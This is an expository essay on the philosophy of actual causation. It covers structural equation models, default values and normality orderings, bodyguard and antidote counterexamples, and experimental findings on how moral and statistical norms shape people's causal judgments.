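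This seems wrong because the antidote protected the victim only from a danger it had itself brought about. If the first bodyguard had done nothing, the drink would have been safe. In the story of the hiker who ducks a falling boulder, the danger leads to the protective act, but here the order is reversed. Hitchcock's 2001 test, which holds events off the causal path fixed, gives the expected answer about the boulder but the wrong one about the bodyguards. He labelled the bodyguard case CH, for "counterexample to Hitchcock".

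Halpern and Hitchcock say that most people, "although by no means all", deny that the antidote caused the survival in the staged poisoning. McDonald reports that Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens accept that it did. Because of this disagreement, the case of an antidote without a poison is better evidence that something is missing from the equations.

### Default and deviant values

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, adds information about which value of each variable is the default, and all other values are deviant. The default is the value one would expect without any information about intervening causes, and it corresponds to what Halpern and Hitchcock call the typical value. A default state typically lasts until something disturbs it.

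The default depends on the theory one has in mind. In everyday biology, people stay alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. A physiologist, who knows how much work it takes to keep a body going, might say the reverse. The default also depends on the starting point, so in a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Hitchcock also offers the rules of thumb that temporary events and human actions requiring voluntary movement are usually deviant. By these rules, the defaults in the two bodyguard stories are no poison, no antidote and a living victim.

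Hitchcock then states his Principle of Sufficient Reason, that a variable X takes a default value whenever all its parents do. The parents of X are the variables on the right-hand side of X's equation. Models need not obey this principle, but if X violates it, something outside the model must explain why X is deviant.

The principle leads to a test of whether part of a model is self-contained. The causal network from X to Y contains X, Y and every variable on a path of arrows between them. It is self-contained if each variable with parents in the network takes a default value when all those parents do and any parents outside the network keep their actual values. Hitchcock holds that, in a self-contained network, X = x is a cause of Y = y if and only if Y depends on X in the simple but-for sense.

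The table shows what this gives for the four stories.

| Candidate cause | Network | Self-contained? | But-for dependence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | M, FF | No. Without the match, the lightning still starts a fire | No | Open |
| Antidote without a poison | B, VS | Yes | No | Not a cause |
| Assassin's poison | A, B, D | No. If the assassin refrains, the backup acts | No | Open |
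| Antidote in the staged poisoning | A, P, VS | Yes | No | Not a cause |

None of the four candidates passes the but-for test. Under Hitchcock's thesis, the two antidotes are therefore not causes. The thesis gives no verdict on the match or the assassin's poison, because something else in the story masks the dependence, so Hitchcock turns to one of the more elaborate counterfactual definitions for them. The proposal thus separates the two cases in each pair, but only when combined with another account of causation. Hitchcock calls the result "rather disjunctive" and claims only that people are strongly inclined to judge in line with the thesis.

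The distinction also applies within a single model. Suppose an assassin does poison the coffee and a bodyguard who has the antidote withholds it. The death depends on both the poisoning and the bodyguard's inaction. The network from the poison to the death is self-contained, but the one from the bodyguard's inaction to the death is not, because withholding an antidote leads to death only if there is poison. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on the inaction "parasitic dependence" and leaves open whether it is causation.

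Hall also concluded in 2007 that the equations need a distinction between default and deviant states. Roughly, he proposes returning some deviant variables to their defaults, without making anything new happen, and then checking for dependence in the reduced situation. Without the lightning, the fire depends on the match. But removing events never puts poison in the coffee, so the survival never comes to depend on the antidote. According to Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016), Hall further concluded that causal models are only tools for representing a situation one already understands and shouldn't be mistaken for a theory of causation.

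Halpern and Hitchcock later moved from default values of single variables to a normality ordering of whole worlds. Under this ordering, an antidote given when there is no poison does not count as a cause, because the witness world and the actual world are incomparable in normality.

### Objections to the models

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that the definition needs no defaults and that people have modelled the stories badly. They accept that people often overlook normal events when looking for causes, but regard this as a general bias in human thinking. Similar biases affect judgments of probability, and nobody would build defaults into the probability calculus because of them. Nappo quotes them as saying that default-relativity often seems "to come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism.

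McDonald also points out that if the rules about who may borrow pens from a department office help to determine what caused what, then causation is not independent of human minds. Hitchcock accepts this consequence because the equations remain objective, and they are enough to predict what will happen and which interventions would change it. People need actual causation mainly to assign responsibility afterwards, and he thinks practical considerations can influence those judgments. This division is reasonable, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks responsibility should rest on an independent fact about who caused what.

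Blanchard and Schaffer argue that the model of the antidote without a poison leaves out whether the antidote neutralized anything. If a variable for that is added, the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the same remedy in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable" to their own. The enlarged model has the same equations as a case in which Suzy's rock breaks a window just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw corresponds to the antidote, and neither seems to be a cause, so the remaining isomorphism is harmless.

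The remedy works less well for the staged poisoning. Let N = 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison. The equations become P = A, N = min(A, P) and VS = max(N, 1 − P), which no longer match those for the backup assassin. But the antidote still counts as a cause, because if there is poison and no antidote, nothing neutralizes the poison and the victim dies. According to McDonald, Blanchard and Schaffer reply that the definition may be at fault. Since the two models now differ, a better definition could treat them differently.

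That hope seems misplaced, because one can write a new preemption story to fit the enlarged model. Suppose the backup's poison would destroy the assassin's if both were in the drink, but is deadly itself. Let T = 1 if the assassin's poison takes effect. Then:

- B = 1 − A
- T = min(A, 1 − B)
- D = max(T, B)

Replacing B with 1 − P, T with N and D with VS turns these into the equations of the enlarged staged poisoning. In the new story the assassin poisons the drink, the poison works and the victim dies, so the assassin surely caused the death. Any definition that uses only equations and values and gives this verdict must also imply that the bodyguard's antidote caused the survival, however its clauses are revised.

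McDonald suggests accepting this verdict. The equation for N is correct only if the bodyguard added enough of the right antidote to neutralize the poison, and it doesn't sound so wrong to say that adding enough of the right antidote caused the victim to survive. People may be reluctant to say so because saving someone's life normally earns approval, and this bodyguard, who also caused the danger, doesn't deserve it. McDonald concedes that anyone who firmly rejects the verdict still has a reason to prefer an account with defaults. Accepting the verdict seems a fair option, since opinions about the staged poisoning differ anyway, but it would be much less attractive if the coffee had never contained any poison.

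### Which variables a model needs

Blaming the model for a wrong verdict requires a rule about which variables a good model contains, because otherwise one could always add variables until the verdict came out right. Hitchcock said in 2007 that a model must have enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of a situation. Blanchard and Schaffer rely on the same idea, though they admit that it is incomplete.

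McDonald proposes Evident Mediation, which distinguishes two ways a new variable can stand between an earlier variable and a later one. When someone pulls a trigger, the hammer drops and the gun fires. Given what the hammer does, the trigger makes no further difference, so a variable for the hammer replaces the trigger in the equation for the gun. McDonald calls such a variable fully mediating and regards leaving it out as harmless.

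Neutralization, by contrast, depends partly on whether there is poison, but survival still depends on the poison directly, because if nothing is neutralized, the victim lives only if there was no poison. Both variables therefore appear in the equation for survival. McDonald calls a variable like neutralization partially mediating. Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event that would be partially mediating if added alone, without changing the meanings of the other variables.

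Examples other than the antidote cases also support the rule. If Suzy breaks a window with a rock, and Billy would have thrown one had she not, the rule requires a variable for Billy's throw. Without that variable, we couldn't use any definition to find the dependence that makes Suzy's throw a cause. The rule also doesn't require adding variables endlessly. If a billiard ball rolls into a pocket and there was nothing on the table for it to hit, the model doesn't need a variable for a collision that could have stopped it.

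The rule doesn't come with a reliable way to tell whether a model satisfies it. McDonald suggests checking for obvious omissions and checking whether the model reproduces people's causal intuitions. The second check is awkward here because the dispute is about whether equations alone can reproduce those intuitions. McDonald replies that what it takes to satisfy the rule is a separate question from how one finds out whether a model does. That is true, but it gives little help to someone trying to decide a disputed case.

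### Nappo's case against both sides

Nappo shares many of Blanchard and Schaffer's complaints about normality but also doubts their remedy. He criticizes the rule, in Halpern's and Hitchcock's accounts, that a witness counts only if it is normal enough compared with the actual world.

In one of Nappo's examples, an automatic switch sends a train through the mountains or along the sea, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The sea line is blocked. The switch selects the mountains and the train arrives. The switch's position seems to be a cause of the arrival, yet neither position is the default. If one ranks whole worlds instead, the witness, in which the train goes by the sea and doesn't arrive, is less normal than what happened, because trains normally reach their destinations. The switch then doesn't count as a cause. Ranking the two worlds equally avoids this result, but Nappo thinks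 the only reason to do so is that one already knows the right answer. A defender could answer that trains normally arrive when the line is clear, so it isn't abnormal for a train to fail to arrive on a blocked line.

In another example, engineers remove a block from the line by activating a security system just as the train approaches. Nappo says this causes the train's safe arrival whether the engineers do it every day or hardly ever. If causal judgments depended on normality, they should change with the engineers' routine. This is a serious challenge if people judge this way, but Nappo relies on his own intuition and doesn't test anyone else's.

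His third example is meant to show that normality leaves some isomorphic cases unsolved. Suzy throws a ball to Billy across a field. A transparent partition stands in the way, but Billy's dog leaps up and catches the ball before it reaches the partition, so the partition did not stop the ball. Let PU = 1 if the partition is up, DC = 1 if the dog catches the ball, and BC = 1 if Billy does. Then 1 − BC = max(PU, DC), which has the same form as the equation for the forest fire. Both the partition and the dog's catch are unusual, so removing them makes the world more normal, and the amended definition counts both as causes.

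Nappo next adds a variable BP, which is 1 if the ball hits the partition, and another for whether the ball is in the dog's mouth. He wrongly concludes that the partition is still a cause. AC2(b) requires Billy to miss the ball even when BP returns to its actual value, 0. But if the dog stays out of the way and the ball doesn't hit the partition, Billy catches it. The partition therefore fails AC2(b), just as the backup's readiness does in the poisoning story. The example does show that ranking worlds can't make up for leaving out the right variables, but it supports Blanchard and Schaffer's remedy, which Nappo meant to put in doubt.

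His more general argument does not depend on that example. Any outcome depends on many things, and Nappo thinks that people use their sense of what is normal to pick out the ones worth blaming or changing. If so, they are already using it when they choose the variables. If some plants die because nobody watered them, their death depends on the Queen's failure to water them as much as on the gardener's. A modeler can include the Queen and rank her omission as normal, or leave her out, but both choices rest on the same view of what queens normally do. Nappo concludes that choosing variables and dealing with isomorphic cases are one problem, and that neither side's equations amount to a complete theory of actual causation.

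This seems right about omissions, which McDonald says Evident Mediation is not meant to handle. It is less convincing about the antidote, because one can see that a model should include neutralization without a view about how assassins or bodyguards normally behave.

### Newer definitions without defaults

Several recent definitions don't use defaults. Beckers's 2021 definition is based on necessary elements of sufficient sets of events. Necessity and sufficiency both depend only on the equations and the values, so renaming the variables doesn't change them. The definition therefore gives the same verdict for the antidote in the three-variable model as for the match.

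Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, start from models that contain only partial information about which events occur. Their basic condition is that c causes e only if some model leaves open whether e occurs but implies that e will occur if c does. They show that their analysis captures more scenarios than any account that looks for counterfactual dependence under certain contingencies. But their basic condition does not separate the isomorphic stories. If a model contains the equation for the forest fire and leaves open whether there is lightning, a match or a fire, adding the match guarantees the fire. Likewise, if a model contains the equation for survival and leaves open whether there is poison or an antidote, adding the antidote guarantees survival. Further conditions could separate the two stories only by using something besides the equations and the values.

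Adding the order of events would not be enough to distinguish these cases. The forest story leaves open whether the lightning or the match came first, so they can be given the same order as the assassin's decision and the bodyguard's antidote. In the other pair, the orders already match, since the assassin acts before the backup would have and the antidote goes in before the poison.

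## The normality ordering and the amended definition

An extended causal model is a causal model together with an ordering of its worlds by how normal they are. The equations still determine what would happen under an intervention. The ordering only limits which witnesses can be used to show that one event caused another. This limit is enough to distinguish the match from the antidote, even though their equations are the same, because a forest with no lightning and no arsonist is normal, but a drink with poison and no antidote is not.

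The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed in 1986 that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change an exceptional part of what led to it rather than a routine one. Halpern gives the example of a commuter who leaves work at 5:30 as usual but gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00 because the traffic is unusually bad. Leaving at 5:20 might have got the commuter home on time, but people name the traffic as the cause.

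### Ranking functions

In 2008 Halpern represented normality with a ranking function κ, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had introduced twenty years earlier. The function assigns each world a natural number or ∞, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. A world of rank 0 is reasonably normal, and one of rank 2 is quite abnormal. At least one world must have rank 0. The statement "if p, then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds.

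Halpern then added a condition to AC2(a). Changing X to x′ and W to w counts only if these values occur together in some world whose rank is no higher than the actual world's. He considered requiring a strictly lower rank, but that gives the wrong result when a candidate wins an election 6 votes to 5. If all voting patterns are equally normal, no change in the votes leads to a more normal world, so none of the six votes would be a cause of the victory.

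Halpern and Pearl had already let modelers dismiss some suppositions as too far-fetched to consider. Halpern argues that no fixed list of far-fetched suppositions will do. Suppose that Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. He is doctor 1's patient, but doctor 1 forgets to treat him and he is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, yet only doctor 1's omission seems to be a cause. If Billy had been doctor 2's patient, only doctor 2's omission would have seemed to be one. So whether treatment by doctor 2 is far-fetched depends on whose patient Billy is. Halpern ranks the worlds like this:

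| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Billy is nobody's patient, and nobody treats him | 0 |
| Billy is one doctor's patient, and that doctor treats him | 1 |
| Billy is one doctor's patient, and nobody treats him | 2 |
| Billy is one doctor's patient, and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. The world in which doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. The world in which doctor 2 treats doctor 1's patient has rank 3, and Halpern concludes that doctor 2's omission is not a cause.

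Doctor 2's omission does count as a cause, however, because the updated definition also lets us change whose patient Billy is. In the world where Billy is doctor 2's patient and doctor 2 treats him, he recovers, and that world has rank 1. AC2(b) also holds, since Billy stays ill as long as nobody treats him, whoever's patient he is.

We could avoid this by leaving Billy as doctor 1's patient, as the modified definition requires, and ranking the resulting world. But Halpern also wants the treatment to count as a cause of the recovery when doctor 1 does treat Billy. In that case, the actual world has rank 1, and the world in which doctor 1 neglects Billy has rank 2. Halpern gets his verdict by supposing that Billy was nobody's patient, which is the kind of change we have just ruled out.

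### Worlds that cannot be compared

Any two ranks are either equal or one is higher, so a ranking function makes every pair of worlds comparable. Halpern and Hitchcock dropped this assumption in their 2015 paper. They use a partial preorder ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. It has to meet only two requirements:

- Every world is at least as normal as itself.
- If s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″.

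If s ⪰ s′ but not s′ ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal than s′, written s ≻ s′. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ s′. If neither holds, the worlds are incomparable, which is different from being equally normal. Halpern and Hitchcock think incomparability is plausible when different kinds of norms are involved, or when comparing the behaviour of different people or things.

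Halpern and Hitchcock offer a rule of thumb for extending typicality from single variables to whole worlds. A world s is more normal than s′ if at least one variable takes a more typical value in s than in s′ and no variable takes a less typical one. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) states the rule in the same way. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to weigh one departure from the typical against another. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically obey their equations, so a fire that follows from a lightning strike adds no further abnormality.

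In the forest-fire example, the typical values are no lightning and no match. The world with neither is more normal than the world with lightning alone, which is more normal than the world with both. The world with lightning alone and the world with a match alone are incomparable. A ranking function that counted departures from typical values would instead give both rank 1.

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) points out that the ordering usually stays the same from one context to another. Huber instead gives each context its own ranking function, on the grounds that what is normal may vary with the context.

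### The amended clause

Halpern and Hitchcock start from the updated definition and change only AC2(a). Write s_u for the actual world in context u, and s_{X=x′, W=w, u} for the world that results from setting X to x′ and W to w in that context. AC2(a) now requires both of these:

- u ⊨ [X = x′, W = w]¬φ
- s_{X=x′, W=w, u} ⪰ s_u

In words, the witness itself must be at least as normal as the actual world. The 2008 condition required this only of some world with the same values of X and W as the witness.

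The new requirement excludes witnesses that are less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* describes the amendment as disallowing worlds that are less normal than the actual one. The two conditions are equivalent only if every two worlds are comparable, and the result in the antidote case depends on whether incomparable witnesses are excluded.

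The match remains a cause of the forest fire. Its witness is the world with no lightning, no match and no fire, which is more normal than the actual world.

### The antidote case

The bodyguard has put an antidote in coffee that contains no poison. Halpern in 2008 and Halpern and Hitchcock in 2010 ranked the possibilities as follows:

| Poison (A) | Antidote (B) | Survival (VS) | Rank | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
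| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | actual world |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | witness |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |

Both papers state that the witness is less normal than the actual world, which would prevent the antidote from being a cause. But Huber pointed out that the two worlds have the same rank under the papers' own ranking. The condition requires only that the witness's rank be no higher than the actual world's, so the witness satisfies it and the antidote still counts as a cause of the survival.

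Huber's repair is to compare the witness with something other than the actual world. He requires that

κ(X = x′ and W = w) ≤ κ(W = w*)

where w* stands for the actual values of the variables in W, and the rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. In the antidote case, W contains only the poison variable, whose actual value is 0. The most normal world without poison has no antidote either, and its rank is 0. The witness has rank 1, so it fails the test and the antidote is not a cause.

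In their 2015 repair, Halpern and Hitchcock give up the ranking function. Poison and antidote are both atypical in coffee. The actual world contains the antidote but no poison, while the witness contains poison but no antidote. Each world is typical in one respect and atypical in the other, so the rule of thumb makes them incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. Under the modified definition, the antidote was part of a cause together with the absence of poison. Adding the new requirement rules this out too, because the witness for that pair is the same world.

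Under both repairs, the match is still a cause of the fire. When the coffee is actually poisoned, the antidote is also a cause of the victim's survival, because removing it makes the world more normal and the victim dies.

The two repairs differ on whether the absence of poison is a cause of the survival. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's repair it is not, because its witness is also the world with poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock say that this does not strike them as especially counterintuitive. Under Huber's repair it is a cause, because W now contains the antidote variable and the witness has rank 1, the same as the most normal world with an antidote. Huber's answer seems better here, because "nobody poisoned the coffee" is a good explanation of why the victim lived.

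The verdict that the antidote is not a cause does not really depend on treating the witness and the actual world as incomparable. If poisoning a drink is a bigger departure from the normal than adding a needless antidote, the witness ranks below the actual world, and the antidote still fails to be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock find that ordering less natural, but it seems reasonable, since poisoning is attempted murder and adding the antidote is a precaution. The verdict does require poisoning to be atypical. Some readers objected that assassins typically poison people, which would make the witness the more normal world and the antidote a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong and, from the victim's point of view, unusual.

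### Grading causes

An effect usually has several causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, but people asked for a cause tend to mention only one. Halpern and Hitchcock use the normality ordering to compare causes, and suggest that people pick the best one. A witness is a best witness for a cause if no other witness for that cause is strictly more normal. A cause is better when its best witness is more normal. People should then be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal, and less willing when a rival cause is as good or better.

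If a fire needed both a lit match and oxygen, each is a but-for cause. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match, which is at least as normal as what happened, so the match is a cause under the amended definition. The oxygen is not, because its witness is a world where somebody lights a match in air without oxygen, which is much less normal than what happened. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, that witness is at least as normal as what happened, so the oxygen is a cause too.

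Grading also gives a reason why causes seem to weaken along a chain. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match sets fire to some rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer suffers a large loss, and a mentally unstable executive at the insurer commits suicide. The match led to the suicide only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. All of these are atypical, and any witness for the match must include them, because if any one were missing, the match would not have led to the suicide and AC2(b) would fail. A witness for the insurer's loss needs only the unstable executive. The loss therefore has a more normal best witness and is the better cause, although the match still counts as one. This ranking depends on the updated definition, under which the witness for the loss can remove the rum, the other flammable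 material and the policy. The modified definition would keep them at their actual values, so the loss would no longer be the better cause.

The law has a related doctrine about intervening acts. Suppose that Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Here Halpern and Hitchcock do compare departures in different variables, because the law ranks states of mind by culpability. They take Bob's carelessness to be the least atypical, followed by Anne's negligence and then malice.

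| Bob's state of mind | What remains in the best witness for Anne | What remains in the best witness for Bob | Better cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne |
| Malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob |

Anne's conduct is the same in both cases, but it becomes the lesser cause when Bob is malicious. Under the legal doctrine, her negligence is then not a cause at all. The amended definition still counts it as one, because removing it makes the world more normal whatever Bob intended.

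### The unwatered flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The next-door neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause, even though they agree about what depends on what. Halpern and Hitchcock use the ordering to represent this disagreement. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and D = 1 if the flowers die. (This W is a single variable, not the set W in AC2.) The equation is D = H × (1 − W).

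Three worlds matter:

- **Actual:** hot weather, no watering, dead flowers (H = 1, W = 0, D = 1)
- **Cool:** cool weather, no watering, live flowers (H = 0, W = 0, D = 0)
- **Watered:** hot weather, watering, live flowers (H = 1, W = 1, D = 0)

The cool world is the witness for the weather, and the watered world is the witness for the neighbour's omission. Without the normality ordering, both the weather and the omission are causes. The table shows orderings that yield each of the four positions, along with typical values that would produce those orderings under the rule of thumb.

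| Position | Typical values | Ordering | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) | H = 0, W = 0 | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | no |
| Omissions are genuine causes (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) | no value of H or W is more typical | cool ≡ watered ≡ actual | yes, as much as the weather |
| Omissions are causes of a secondary kind (Phil Dowe, Ned Hall) | H = 0, and neither value of W is more typical | cool ≻ watered ≡ actual | yes, but the weather is a better one |
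| It depends on what the neighbour was supposed to do (Sarah McGrath) | H = 0, and W = 1 only if the neighbour should have watered | watered ≻ actual if so, actual ≻ watered if not | only if the neighbour should have watered |

If omissions are never causes, we need a way to tell omissions from actions. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath may be doing something or merely not breathing. If omissions are always causes, then every neighbour on the street helped to kill the flowers, including those nobody had asked to water them. McGrath's position avoids this because the world in which a neighbour waters the flowers is normal enough for the omission to count as a cause only if that neighbour had some duty to water them.

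Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest representing Lewis's and Schaffer's position with the same ordering as Dowe's and Hall's, but with a much smaller gap between the cool world and the watered one. A preorder ranks worlds but doesn't measure the gaps between them, so this would need some further measure of normality. They also suggest making the two worlds equally normal, which works with a preorder.

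Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a neighbour who was known to be unreliable but whom the homeowner had asked to water the flowers. The case raises the question of whether people can avoid being causes by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that such a neighbour is just as blameworthy, but that people may see the neighbour's failure to water the flowers as less of a cause because they will also hold the homeowner responsible for choosing that neighbour.

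### Whether such a flexible ordering explains anything

An ordering that can be adjusted to fit all four positions may seem to explain none of them. Halpern and Hitchcock raised a similar worry in 2010, that a modeler can make any claim of actual causation false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) repeats the warning and concludes that normality makes it harder to justify a choice of model.

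The amendment only adds a requirement to AC2(a), so no normality ordering can make a single event a cause if the updated definition already excluded it. For example, the backup assassin's readiness is not a cause of the victim's death under any ordering.

Within that limit, the objection is partly right. Halpern and Hitchcock offer a framework for representing causal judgments and leave open which considerations do or should affect them. Of the four positions, only McGrath's is really about norms. Moore thinks that causation is a relation between events, that an event is a change, and that not watering flowers isn't a change. The framework can reproduce his verdict on the flowers by treating a system's starting state as typical and any change as atypical, but normality plays no part in his argument.

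An ordering can explain a causal judgment if one settles the ordering first. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge this, noting that a norm such as "don't cause problems" would be useless because one would have to know who caused the problem before knowing who had broken the norm. They also expect people to argue for their orderings. A lawyer who claims that a defendant caused harm has to defend the choice of what is normal, and the other side can attack it.

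Once fixed, a normality ordering applies to every causal claim in the model, so it can have unwanted consequences. The ranks for the antidote and for the hundred doctors both gave wrong answers, which could not have happened if the framework could be freely adjusted to fit anything.

### What is objective and what is not

Norms differ between people and societies, so many readers will worry about including them in a definition of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock list five worries: that causation would become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context, and vague. They accept that all five apply to actual causation but deny that they apply to causal structure. Causal structure is the pattern of dependence that the equations describe, and *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* calls it the objective core of causation. The difference is easy to miss in English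 because the verb "cause" is used for both.

The usual view in philosophy, which Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate with Lewis, also has an objective part and a pragmatic part. On that view, actual causation is objective because the objective dependences between events determine which events are actual causes. Pragmatic considerations matter only when people pick out one of these as "the" cause. John Stuart Mill had similarly said that we have no right, philosophically speaking, to call one of the conditions the cause and leave out the rest. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the structure is objective and the selection is not, but they place actual causation in the pragmatic part because they think the considerations people use to select a cause also distinguish the match from the antidote.

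That last step is open to doubt. The amended definition rejects both the oxygen and the antidote as causes because their witnesses are not normal enough. But someone who calls oxygen a mere background condition will usually admit, when pressed, that the fire would not have happened without it, whereas the victim would have lived even without the antidote. Leaving out the antidote seems to describe correctly what happened, but leaving out the oxygen seems to be a choice about what to mention, as Lewis would say. One can therefore accept Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of the antidote and still side with Lewis about the oxygen.

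The normality ordering need not be subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that someone who wants to keep norms out of a theory of causation can define a system's typical behaviour as what it does when nothing disturbs it. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, an undisturbed body keeps moving at a constant velocity.

Huber thinks that extended causal models receive "incredulous stares" because their normality ordering is partly subjective, and that they need such an ordering only because their theory of counterfactuals is incomplete. He therefore reinterprets the ranks as objective distances between worlds, which also determine what would have happened under different suppositions. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately keep these roles separate. In their account, the equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ordering affects only which witnesses count.

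## Statistical, moral and functional norms in causal judgment

Something can be normal because it happens often, because morality, the law or an office policy requires it, or because it is how a machine or an organ is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock allow all three kinds of norm to shape the normality ordering and leave it to psychologists to find out which ones affect people's causal judgments.

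Something can be normal in one of these senses but not in another, since most people may break a rule. But Halpern and Hitchcock think that people often substitute one sense for another. People are bad at keeping track of frequencies, so they may predict what others will do from what others ought to do. They also sometimes judge what people ought to do from what most people do, which can have bad results. Less than a century ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if it were wrong to do what most people don't.

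### The pen experiment

The philosopher Julia Driver suggested that people pick out rule-breakers as causes only because breaking rules is unusual. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in 2008 with a story in which breaking the rule was common. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

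On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did. Either could have prevented the problem by not taking a pen, and both did what people in their position usually do, but only the professor broke a rule.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, add that each participant rated only one of the two statements, so nobody had to choose between the professor and the assistant. They report averages of 5.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Converting the original figures to this scale by adding four gives 6.2 and 2.8, so one of the figures for the professor is probably a misprint, though both are well above the midpoint.

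The amended definition reproduces people's judgments here only if the rule outweighs the habit. Let A = 1 if the assistant takes a pen, P = 1 if the professor does, and N = 1 if there are no pens left, with N = min(A, P). The witness for the professor is the world in which only the assistant takes a pen. The rule makes this world more normal than the actual one, while the professors' habit makes it less normal. If neither outweighs the other, the two worlds are incomparable and the professor is not a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe avoid this by supposing that people combine frequencies and rules into a single degree of normality.

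### Breaking a norm without being to blame

People might call the professor the cause only because they blame him. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave questionnaires to 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In two of the stories in the questionnaires, a norm was broken but nobody was to blame for the outcome.

In the first story, a hospital intern wants to give a patient a drug for kidney problems and needs two signatures. The pharmacist confirms the drug is in stock and signs. The doctor knows the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids this use of it, but signs anyway. The patient recovers with no ill effects. In the second story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red one is not, but one day both do.

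The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that each factor caused the outcome.

| Factor | Broke a norm? | All participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | yes | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Pharmacist's decision | no | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Red wire touching the battery | yes | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Black wire touching the battery | no | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The wires are better evidence than the doctor because participants had no reason to disapprove of a wire. They might still have disapproved of the doctor's recklessness, even though nobody can be blamed for a recovery. The average rating for the doctor among all participants was also just below the midpoint, so the policy violation made people less opposed to the causal claim but did not make them agree with it on average.

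Samland and Waldmann, in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, compare three explanations of why norms affect causal judgments, including the culpable control model and the counterfactual account. According to the culpable control model, people exaggerate the influence of someone who breaks a norm, so they should also overestimate how strongly that person's action affects the outcome. In the counterfactual account, norms affect only which alternatives people consider when selecting a cause, not their understanding of what depends on what. This account matches the division between the structural equations and the normality ordering in an extended causal model.

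Blame after the fact also poorly explains people's causal judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports four experiments that used videos instead of written stories and asked about the cause of a future outcome. People again chose norm-violating factors more often than norm-conforming ones, and this was not mainly because they saw the factors as agents.

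### Whether frequency matters as well

In the abstract of a January 2026 lecture, published on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe still proposes that people's judgments of normality mix how frequent something is with how good it is. *Who Caused It?* (2025) notes that earlier research covered a narrow set of scenarios, with two causes occurring at the same time, and examines chains, where one event leads to the next. In chains, unusual events and forbidden ones affect people's choice of a cause differently. A single ranking that merges the two kinds of abnormality would lose that difference.

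Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, doubt that frequency directly affects causal judgments about people. On their view, saying that someone caused an outcome is close to saying that the person is responsible for it, and frequency matters only when it affects responsibility. They distinguish what is typical of a group from what is typical of one person. A group's habits should make no difference, because it is a poor excuse that everybody else was doing it. A person's own habits should matter, because someone who jaywalks every day makes an accident more likely and so seems more responsible for it than someone who jaywalks once. The normality ordering suggests the opposite, since it makes a habitual act more normal and so less of a cause.

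The earlier evidence on this was weak. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby had changed the pen story so that assistants rarely took pens. They expected this to make people more willing to call the assistant a cause, but it didn't. Agreement about the professor differed from Knobe and Fraser's result, but the comparison was unplanned and involved students in two countries, and one of the studies had only 18 participants.

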